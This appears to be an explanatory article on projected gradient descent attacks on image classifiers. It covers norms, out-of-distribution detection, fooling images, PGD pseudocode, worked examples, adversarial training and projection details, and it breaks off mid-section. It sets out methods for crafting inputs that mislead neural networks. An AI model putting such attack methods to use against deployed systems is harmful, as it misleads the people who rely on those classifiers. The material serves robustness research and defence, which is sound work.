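# Projected gradient descent attacks and how they differ from attacks that build out-of-distribution inputs

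## Classifiers, features and distances between images

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for finding a small change to an image or other input that makes a neural network give the wrong label. The attacker starts with an image that the network labels correctly, changes its pixels in a series of small steps, and trims the total change whenever it exceeds a fixed limit. Researchers use PGD to measure how easily someone could mislead a model. They also use it in adversarial training, where they run new attacks on the training images throughout training and teach the model to label the altered images correctly.

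A related attack takes nearly the same steps as PGD but starts from an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a chest X-ray given to a classifier of everyday objects. The attacker adjusts the X-ray until the network's internal features match those of an ordinary photograph, although a person would still see an X-ray. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed this attack and modelled its procedure on PGD.

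### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The input, x, is the list of all these numbers. For an image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, the list contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

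An image classifier assigns a label to an image x in two stages. Most of the network is an encoder, f, which reduces x to a much shorter list of numbers, z = f(x), called the feature vector. In ResNet-18, one of the networks that Liang and colleagues attacked, the feature vector has 512 entries. The network learns what each entry represents during training, which favours features that help tell the training classes apart. A final layer then combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier for it produces 1,000 logits.

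The last operation, softmax, converts logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If a classifier of cats, dogs and birds gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax returns probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People often read the largest probability as the model's confidence, which can be a mistake. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that exponentials grow so fast that a small increase in a logit can change the probabilities a lot. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The digits' probabilities must add up to 1, and the classifier had no option for "none of these".

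### The gradient with respect to the input

During training, a loss function measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For the image above, the loss is −ln(0.67), or about 0.4, if the correct class is cat, and about 2.4 if it is bird. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Each adjustment uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly on its own. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient efficiently by working backwards from the loss through the layers.

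The calculation can also go one step further back, to the pixels. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has 150,528 entries, each giving the effect of one input number on the loss. Moving the image slightly along this gradient raises the loss, which makes the correct label less likely. To steer the classifier towards a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and moves the image against its gradient.

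This calculation requires white-box access, which *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) defines as knowing everything about the trained network, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calculates that a black-box attacker would need 120,001 queries to estimate the gradient for a single 200 × 200 colour image by slightly changing one input value at a time, whereas a white-box attacker needs one pass of backpropagation. The standard forms of PGD and the feature-matching attack both assume white-box access.

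### Measuring the size of a change

The change that an attacker adds to an input is the perturbation, δ, and the largest change allowed is the radius, ε. To compare the two, the attacker needs a norm, which is a rule for giving a change a single size. Take a grey image of just two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.20, and suppose the attacker changes them to 0.53 and 0.16. The perturbation is (0.03, −0.04), and the three common norms measure it differently:

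- L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.04.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.07.

These norms give very different sizes for the same change to a real image. Changing each of 150,528 numbers by 0.01 gives an L∞ size of 0.01, an L2 size of about 3.9 and an L1 size of about 1,505. A radius therefore means little without its norm. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated radius, also means little unless the norm is given.

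*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why tiny changes can do so much damage. It starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, the output rises by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. An image with more pixels therefore allows a larger effect on the output, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to be the main cause of their vulnerability.

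None of these norms matches human eyesight very well. As Mucsányi and colleagues note, shifting a picture by one pixel is invisible to a person but can produce a large L2 distance, while a little noise on a smooth surface can be obvious. Researchers use the norms because they are easy to compute and enforce, and because people mostly cannot see the change at a small enough radius.

### In and out of distribution

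An in-distribution input is the kind that would come from the same source as the model's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other source. The formal definition uses probability distributions, but nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs of everyday objects, so in practice people draw the boundary by choosing datasets or by looking at the images.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used separate datasets to distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) images. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and used pictures from a collection of scenes as their OOD examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with this re-use of existing datasets. The method is convenient, but the datasets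 can overlap. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined the collections commonly used as OOD tests for ImageNet classifiers and found that in some of them, more than half of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class. They made a new test set and checked every image in it. Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from medical scans and random noise, which are clearly different from ImageNet photographs.

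It is harder to say whether a change of style makes an image OOD. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that is trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a method for OOD detection, would count the drawings as in-distribution, because the class is familiar and the classifier should be able to handle them. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) would count them as OOD, because it applies the term to any difference between the training and test distributions. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, complain that this ambiguity misleads people about how much progress they have made, and they separate four meanings of the term. A chest X-ray is OOD for an ImageNet classifier under either definition, but it is much less clear whether a photograph of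 a dog with a faint perturbation is.

### Scoring suspicious inputs

An OOD detector scores each input and rejects it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel uses the largest softmax probability as the score, and a low value suggests that the input is OOD. Other detectors use the feature vector z, commonly by computing the Mahalanobis distance from z to the nearest cluster of training features. This distance accounts for how widely the features spread in each direction.

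The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random in-distribution one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two OOD images receive suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two in-distribution images receive 0.6 and 0.2. The detector ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on this ranking and not on any threshold, so a detector can score well even when the classifier is confident on OOD inputs. For example, the softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 0.85 at separating handwritten digits from typeface characters. The digit classifier's average confidence on the typeface characters was 92%, but its confidence on handwritten digits tended to be even higher.

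Detectors of this sort are limited because they can use only the information the classifier has kept. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The overlap in that experiment arose without an attacker, whereas the feature-matching attack deliberately produces the same kind of overlap for an image the attacker chooses.

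### Two early discoveries

Small changes to an input can flip the label a classifier gives it. In work that first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, followed the gradient of a classifier's score while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original. Whenever a step went too far, they moved the input back to the boundary. Under an L1 limit, they got a simple classifier to take a handwritten 3 for a 7, though Yuan and colleagues remark that a person could easily spot the altered digits. They also got malicious PDF files past a linear detector almost every time by adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found changes that people could hardly see, and named the results adversarial examples. They searched for the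 smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. For every network they studied, they found such a change for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet accuracy was still 51%. Since the noise was many times larger, the difference came from the direction of the change. Theorists are still working on the phenomenon, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

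The other line of research dropped the original image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by mutating them at random and keeping those that raised the network's confidence in some class. Within 50 generations, this produced patterns that no person would recognise as digits but that a digit classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. For a network trained on ImageNet, evolving regular patterns gave a median confidence of 88% across the classes. Following the gradient with respect to the input, starting from an average image plus a little noise, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues called all of these "fooling images". They attributed them to the way a classifier divides up the entire space of possible images, which can make the region assigned to a class far larger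 than the part that real examples occupy. Unlike an adversarial example, which lies just across a class boundary from a real photograph, a fooling image can lie deep inside a class's region and far from any training image.

Researchers soon treated fooling images and adversarial examples as related but separate. Goodfellow and colleagues discussed fooling images in an appendix, calling them "rubbish class" examples, and showed that making them didn't require an evolutionary algorithm. They started from random noise and took a single gradient step towards a chosen class, which fooled a CIFAR-10 network about 75% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. The result is an OOD adversarial example, meaning an OOD input perturbed so that a classifier confidently assigns it a chosen class. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced an iterative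 attack very close to PGD and mentioned such images only in a footnote, as "another kind of adversarially constructed input, designed to have no true class".

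## How the projected gradient descent attack works

In a perturbation attack, the attacker starts from an image x with the correct label y. The network's weights stay fixed, and the attacker solves this problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ of size at most ε

Here L is usually cross-entropy loss, and the model misclassifies the image when another class scores higher than the correct one. The altered image x + δ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

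Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a network of useful size. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) points out that the underlying verification problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The exact methods of the time could handle networks of only a few hundred nodes. PGD is an approximate method that raises the loss L in a series of short steps. It is called descent, although the attacker increases the loss, because optimisation problems are usually written as minimisation, and maximising L is the same as minimising −L.

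### A single step

Suppose that the attacker computes the gradient only once. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with entries g₁, g₂ and so on. For small changes, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker cannot affect the first term and so tries to make the rest as large as possible. Under an L∞ limit, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other entries are. The best choice is therefore to move every input number as far as the limit allows, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

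δ = ε · sign(g)

The sign function replaces each positive entry with 1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this step from the linear approximation and named it the fast gradient sign method.

Under an L∞ limit, the attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, because the linear estimate of the loss rises most when every number changes by the full radius in the direction of its sign. Take an input of three numbers with gradient (0.5, −2, 0.1) and a radius of 0.01. The sign step is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), which raises the linear estimate by 0.005 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.026. If the attacker instead scaled the gradient down until its largest entry had size 0.01, the step would be (0.0025, −0.01, 0.0005) and the gain about 0.021. The gain is smaller because this step barely changes the first and third numbers, even though the L∞ limit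 allows each to change by 0.01.

The step's effectiveness depends on how accurate the linear approximation is. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, for a smooth loss, the step falls short of the best possible perturbation by an amount that shrinks with the square of ε, so halving a small radius cuts the shortfall to roughly a quarter. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, there is no shortfall. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after a sign step with ε = 0.25. The step also worked against neural networks, where it is only an approximation. At the same radius, one digit classifier mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

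### Several smaller steps

The gradient at x describes the loss very close to x, and it may be a poor guide further away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore split the move into short steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method starts from the clean image and repeats this update:

new image = Clip(current image + α · sign(gradient of the loss at the current image))

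The step size α sets how far each input number moves in one step. Clip changes any number that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid pixel range, to the nearest allowed value.

Kurakin and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255 and a step size of 1. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. A pixel value that changes by 1 per step needs ε steps to reach the limit, so the rule leaves a few steps to spare. They chose it as a rule of thumb that kept the amount of computation manageable.

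Both the fast method and the basic iterative method push the model away from the correct label without choosing which wrong label replaces it. On ImageNet, which has many similar classes, this can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues also introduced the iterative least-likely-class method, which targets the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image. Each step moves the image against the gradient of the loss for that class. This typically causes a more serious mistake, such as taking a dog for an airplane.

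### The full algorithm

The modern form of the attack comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The update is the same as in the basic iterative method, but the attacker starts from a random point within the allowed radius and can run the whole attack several times from different points. Later users added some bookkeeping, and a complete version looks like this:

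```
Input: image x, correct label y, radius ε, step size α,
       number of steps T, number of starts R

 1  best ← x
 2  repeat R times:
 3      δ ← random values between −ε and ε, one per input number
 4      clip δ so that x + δ stays between 0 and 1
 5      repeat T times:
 6          g ← gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to the input
 7          δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
 8          clip each entry of δ to the range −ε to ε
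 9          clip δ so that x + δ stays between 0 and 1
10          if the model mislabels x + δ: return x + δ
11          if L(x + δ, y) > L(best, y): best ← x + δ
12  return best
```

Lines 8 and 9 are the projection that gives the method its name. Line 10 stops the attack once it succeeds, which saves time when the attacker only needs a wrong label. Someone who wants the highest possible loss, for instance to train a model on the result, would leave it out. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that three popular software libraries ran every step without checking whether the attack had already succeeded. Line 11 matters because the last point is not always the best one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) also keep a record of the best point in their version, described in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for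 PGD-based Adversarial Testing*.

No step size or number of steps is standard. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale, with 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. Gowal and colleagues describe a fixed step of about ε/10 as typical, but it was not the best choice for any model they tested. Doldo and colleagues used a step of ε/4. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests plotting the loss after each step and trying a smaller step size if the loss does not improve fairly steadily.

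For a model with no defence, the settings hardly matter. With a radius of 4/255, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off, and the normally trained model usually misclassified the image after the first step. With three random starts per image, the attack reduced the model's accuracy from 91.6% to zero.

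### Choosing a target or a different norm

To make PGD produce a particular wrong label t, the attacker changes the loss and reverses the step. Lines 6 and 7 become:

g ← gradient of L(x + δ, t) with respect to the input
δ ← δ − α · sign(g)

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the target class t, and the attacker keeps the point with the lowest loss instead of the highest. The least-likely-class method is a targeted attack with no random start, where t is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability on the original input.

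An L2 limit requires a different step. It applies to the overall length of δ, so a large change to one input number leaves less room for changes to the others. The attacker should spend more of the allowance where the gradient is large, and the best direction is that of the gradient itself:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

Dividing by the gradient's length, ‖g‖₂, gives every step the length α. If δ is then longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. Under an L1 limit, the best single step changes only the input number with the largest gradient. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the steps for all three norms.

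Even under an L∞ limit, the attacker could replace the sign step after the first step with any other rule that turns gradients into moves, as long as the clipping follows. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign because it made the step size easier to set. Gowal and colleagues got more consistent results with Adam, a common optimiser for training networks that adjusts its steps using past gradients. But they found the sign more efficient in some cases, such as on models whose internal units saturate, meaning that they barely respond once their input is large.

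### Two worked examples

Consider a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the score

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2

The classifier outputs A if the score s is positive and B otherwise. The attacker starts from the clean input (0.60, 0.40), where s = 0.2 and the output is A. The radius is 0.10 and the step size is 0.04, and the example omits the random start to keep the arithmetic simple. The score falls when x₁ falls or x₂ rises, so every sign step lowers x₁ by 0.04 and raises x₂ by 0.04.

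| Step | Before clipping | After clipping | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.56, 0.44) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.52, 0.48) | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.50, 0.50) | −0.3 |

The first step reaches the boundary exactly, and the second takes the input clearly into B. The third would change both values by 0.12, so clipping reduces each change to 0.10. Further steps would end at the same corner.

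Because this score is linear, a single fast gradient sign step of 0.10 would also have reached (0.50, 0.50), so the extra steps gain nothing here. The choice of norm does change the result. With a radius of 0.10 under L2, the best input is about (0.545, 0.483), with a score of about −0.16. With the same radius under L1, the best attack changes only x₂, raising it to 0.50, which gives a score of −0.1.

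Small steps start to matter when the score bends. Take a classifier with a single pixel x and the score

s = |x − 0.56| − 0.02

Again, the answer is A if s is positive and B otherwise, so the classifier answers B only when x is between 0.54 and 0.58. The clean pixel is 0.60, where s = 0.02. Near this point, the score falls as x falls, so the attacker lowers x. A single step of 0.10 overshoots the band and reaches 0.50, where the score is 0.04, further from B than at the start. A step of 0.04 reaches 0.56, where the score is −0.02 and the attack succeeds.

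The bookkeeping is useful with a step of 0.05. The first step moves the pixel to 0.55, which is inside the band. The slope has changed sign there, so the second step returns the pixel to 0.60, and the attack keeps alternating between the two values. An implementation that checks only the final image would report a failure after any even number of steps. Doldo and colleagues found that similar cycles are common at the edge of the allowed region when PGD fails on a well-defended model. Each PGD step depends only on the current point, so once the attack returns to an earlier point it must repeat the same path. Their version stops when it detects a repeat.

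Random starts address a different problem, that the gradient can lead the wrong way from the beginning. Gowal and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has one input and three classes. Lowering the input eventually gives one of the wrong classes the highest score, while raising it brings the other wrong class's score closer to the correct one's but never above it within the radius. A random start has a 50% chance of landing on the side where the gradient leads to a misclassification, so an attack with two starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. In a harder version, where fewer starting points lead to success, an attack with two starts succeeds only 25% of the time.

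### One step against many on real images

Kurakin and colleagues compared the fast, basic iterative and least-likely-class methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They attacked the Inception v3 classifier with radii from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

The fast method roughly halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest radius. Increasing the radius made little further difference until about 32, after which accuracy slowly fell to almost zero at 128. At that radius, the noise was so strong that people could not recognise the images either. The two iterative methods confused the classifier more often while damaging the images less. The basic iterative method produced better adversarial images than the fast method at radii below 48 but stopped improving beyond that. The least-likely-class method made the classifier wrong on most images at fairly small radii. The fast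 method may have plateaued because a larger step can jump past inputs that a smaller step would have reached, as in the one-pixel example, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

The order changed when Kurakin and colleagues printed the images. They used an ordinary office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and cropped the pictures automatically. They deliberately did not control the camera angle or distance with any care. For each method and radius, they used 102 randomly chosen images. They also calculated a destruction rate: of the images that the attack had turned from right to wrong, the share that the classifier got right again after printing and photographing. At a radius of 16, the results were:

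| Method | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photos of attacked images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on the digital files but the weakest after the images were printed and photographed. The samples are small, and each row uses a different set of images, but the methods ranked in the same order by destruction rate at radii of 2, 4 and 8. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods rely on subtler patterns of pixel changes, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy.

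A second test supports this. It used only images on which the attack had succeeded digitally with at least 80% confidence in the wrong answer. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the fast method at a radius of 16, but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method. The iterative method's high confidence seems to have come from finely tuned combinations of pixel values that were lost when the images were printed and photographed.

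"Adversarial examples in the physical world" also reports tests of simpler transformations, applied on a computer to 1,000 images. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods, but no transformation undid every attack. PGD's advantage over a single step therefore depends on the model receiving the altered pixels almost exactly as the attacker left them.

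### The attack as half of a training problem

Mądry and colleagues put the attack and the defence into one formula. Writing θ for the network's weights, they look for

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The average is over the images and labels from the data source, and δ ranges over the allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the start of this section, finding the perturbation of each image that makes the loss largest while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss small even on those perturbed images. Earlier attacks and defences fit the same scheme. For example, the fast gradient sign method approximates the inner maximisation in one step.

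The formula also defines the goal of a defence against any attack. If the inner maximum is small for every image, no allowed perturbation can fool the model. However, this guarantee depends on the true maximum, which PGD can underestimate but never overestimate.

Adversarial training alternates between the two problems, attacking a batch of images with the current weights and then updating the weights on the results. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), discusses whether this update is valid, since it ignores the fact that the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies the update. It implies that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case image. The defender can therefore find that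 image, treat it as fixed, and train on it as usual.

Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, which are a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Common networks have kinks, and PGD finds only a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than at any nearby point. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks are too rare to matter, and that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller part of the allowed region, so training on it makes progress at least there. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

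Training a network on a weak attack can leave it vulnerable to a stronger one. A large CIFAR-10 network trained on fast gradient sign images with a radius of 8 correctly labeled 95.1% of such test images but none of the images made with PGD. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, and it produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can learn to handle only those.

### Many peaks of similar height

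Training against PGD makes sense only if PGD gets reasonably close to the inner maximum. There was good reason to doubt that it would, because a network's loss can have many separate peaks as the input changes, and a method that only climbs from its starting point could stop on a low one. Earlier researchers had concluded that finding the maximum was intractable and used linear approximations instead.

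Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the allowed radius around each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. Each run continued until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both normally trained and adversarially trained networks.

For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The adversarially trained networks had much lower losses than the normally trained ones. In a smaller set of 20 runs per image, the loss rose in much the same way each time and levelled off after a few steps.

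The runs had found many separate peaks in the loss, all of nearly the same height. Mądry and colleagues found that the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and that the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle, although it stayed well above the loss at a random point.

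From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find inputs with significantly higher loss than PGD finds. Such attacks are called first-order attacks because the gradient consists of first derivatives. If the conjecture is right, a model that withstands PGD will also withstand other first-order attacks, so a defender does not have to prepare for each one separately. They compared the idea to modern cryptography, where systems are designed to be secure against attackers with limited computing power rather than against every conceivable attacker.

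"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that its experiment cannot rule out a much higher peak in the loss that random starts almost never reach. If one starting point in a million leads to such a peak, 100,000 random starts will all miss it about 90% of the time. The useful starting region can be far smaller than that, because an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. A region that covers half of the allowed range for each pixel makes up only 1 part in 2⁷⁸⁴ of the whole, or about 1 in 10²³⁶.

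Carlini and colleagues compared an attack with the exact answer on a very small MNIST network, with fewer than 100 hidden units. Instead of PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is also gradient-based and searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. They then used an exact solver to look for the true minimum. Where the solver finished, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 under L∞ and the true minimum averaged 0.038. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for the conjecture, and it does suggest that gradient-based attacks usually do well. But in many cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Random steps before the attack did not help much, whereas a small step towards the known answer was enough for the attack to find it.

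Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found a larger gap in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*. They repeated the test with 100,000 starts on two MNIST images and an adversarially trained network. PGD never produced a wrong label, and its final losses were tightly grouped, as in the original experiment. The researchers then ran an "interval attack" from the same starting points. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a small region around the current point, follows the slope of those bounds to a more promising area, and runs ordinary PGD from there. With this attack, more than 50,000 of the starts ended in a wrong label.

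Wang and colleagues picked these two images because PGD had failed on them and the interval attack had succeeded, so they do not show how common such cases are. Against the adversarially trained network that Mądry's group had released as a public challenge, PGD succeeded on 7.2% of 1,024 randomly chosen digits and the interval attack on 11.6%, a much smaller gap. Still, the two images show that tightly grouped losses are not good evidence that PGD has found the highest peak.

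Wang and colleagues may also have refuted the conjecture, depending on how it is read. They call their method a first-order attack because it follows gradients, but those gradients come from bounds over a whole region. Read narrowly, the conjecture covers only attackers who use the gradient of the loss at individual points. That version still stands, but it offers no protection against an attacker with a better way of choosing where to start.

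## What the clipping step does

When a PGD step moves the image outside the allowed region, the projection replaces it with the nearest allowed image, measured by straight-line distance regardless of which norm sets the limit. The shape of the allowed region depends on the norm, so the projection formula does too.

### Projection under each norm

Suppose that a step has changed a two-pixel image by (−0.12, 0.09), and that the radius is 0.10.

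An L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the projection cuts the first change back to −0.10 and leaves the second at 0.09.

An L2 limit of 0.10 applies to the length of the whole change. For the change (−0.12, 0.09), that length is √(0.12² + 0.09²) = 0.15, so the projection multiplies both entries by 0.10/0.15, which gives (−0.08, 0.06). Both entries shrink, including the 0.09 that was already below 0.10.

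An L1 limit applies to the sum of the entries' sizes, here 0.21. The projection reduces the size of every entry by the same amount, λ, and sets an entry to zero if it is smaller than λ. The attacker chooses λ so that the remaining sizes add up to ε. Here λ is 0.055, and the result is (−0.065, 0.035). To find λ, the attacker sorts the entries by size and works down the list to see how many stay nonzero. If the change had been (−0.12, 0.01), the second entry would have become zero, leaving (−0.10, 0).

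| Norm | Projection of a change δ that is too large |
|---|---|
| L∞ | each δᵢ becomes min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ)) |
| L2 | δ becomes δ · ε / ‖δ‖₂ |
| L1 | each δᵢ becomes sign(δᵢ) · max(0, size of δᵢ − λ) |

### Staying within the pixel range

The projection also has to keep every value within the valid pixel range. Under an L∞ limit, one formula handles both constraints. Kurakin and colleagues apply it to every colour value on the 0–255 scale, where X is the original value and X′ is the value after the step:

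Clip(X′) = min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, X′))

With an original value of 250 and a radius of 16, the result can lie anywhere from 234 to 255. Clipping changes 270 to 255 and 230 to 234. The attacker could also apply the radius limit and the valid-range limit separately, in either order, and get the same result, because each value's range does not depend on the other values.

Under an L2 limit, the order of rescaling and clipping matters. For example, with a clean input of (0.98, 0.50) and a radius of 0.10, a step that ends at (1.10, 0.59) changes the input by (0.12, 0.09), which is too long. Rescaling the change gives (1.06, 0.56), and clipping that to the pixel range gives (1.00, 0.56), which is about 0.063 from the clean input. Clipping first gives (1.00, 0.59), which is about 0.092 from the clean input and needs no rescaling. Both points are allowed, but rescaling first leaves more of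 the radius unused, and only clipping first gives the true projection, which is the allowed point nearest to where the step ended.

Clipping before rescaling doesn't always give the nearest allowed point either. If the step had ended at (1.10, 0.65), this order would give about (0.993, 0.599), while the nearest allowed point is about (1.000, 0.598). The error here is small, and the result is always a valid image within the radius.

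The mismatch is most serious under L1. The usual L1 radius for CIFAR-10 is 12, compared with 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞ (Croce and Hein, 2021, *Mind the Box*). Each number in an image can change by at most 1, so the best single L1 step can't put the entire change of 12 into one number, as it would if pixels had no range. Instead, it pushes several numbers to the ends of their ranges, starting with the one with the largest gradient. Croce and Hein calculated that this step changes about 25 numbers on average for random images of about CIFAR-10 size.

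Two earlier L1 versions of PGD ignored this interaction and projected onto the L1 limit before clipping to the pixel range. Croce and Hein proved that the resulting point is never further from the original image in L1 distance than the exact projection, and that it is strictly closer under fairly weak conditions. For example, take the clean input (0.95, 0.50), a radius of 0.10 and a step to (1.15, 0.55). The L1 projection removes the second change and gives (1.05, 0.50), which is then clipped to (1.00, 0.50). This point uses only half of the radius, while the exact projection, (1.00, 0.55), uses all of it.

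In a simulation, the shortcut produced points far inside the limit when a step changed fewer than 50 numbers, so an attack that relies on such steps can hardly reach much of the allowed region. The exact projection takes about as long to compute. It subtracts a common λ as before, but also caps each change so that the pixel stays within its range.

Switching to the exact projection strengthened almost every attack that Croce and Hein tried, but the older attacks only slightly. They got larger gains by also adapting the step size and the number of pixels changed per step. With 100 steps and a radius of 12, their full attack lowered accuracy more than SLIDE, one of the two older attacks, on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models. The largest difference was on a model that kept 48.8% accuracy under SLIDE but 37.1% under their full attack.

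An attack that misses part of the allowed region can also make adversarial training less effective. When Croce and Hein trained a network on SLIDE images, it still resisted SLIDE, but its accuracy against their stronger attack fell close to zero. Training on their own attack prevented this drop. They weren't sure why, but suspected that SLIDE changed a similar number of pixels in every image, which left the network unprepared for other kinds of L1 change.

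### Clipping after every step

If the attacker projected the image only once, at the end, the earlier steps could move it far outside the radius, where the gradient may be a poor guide to the images that the attacker can use.

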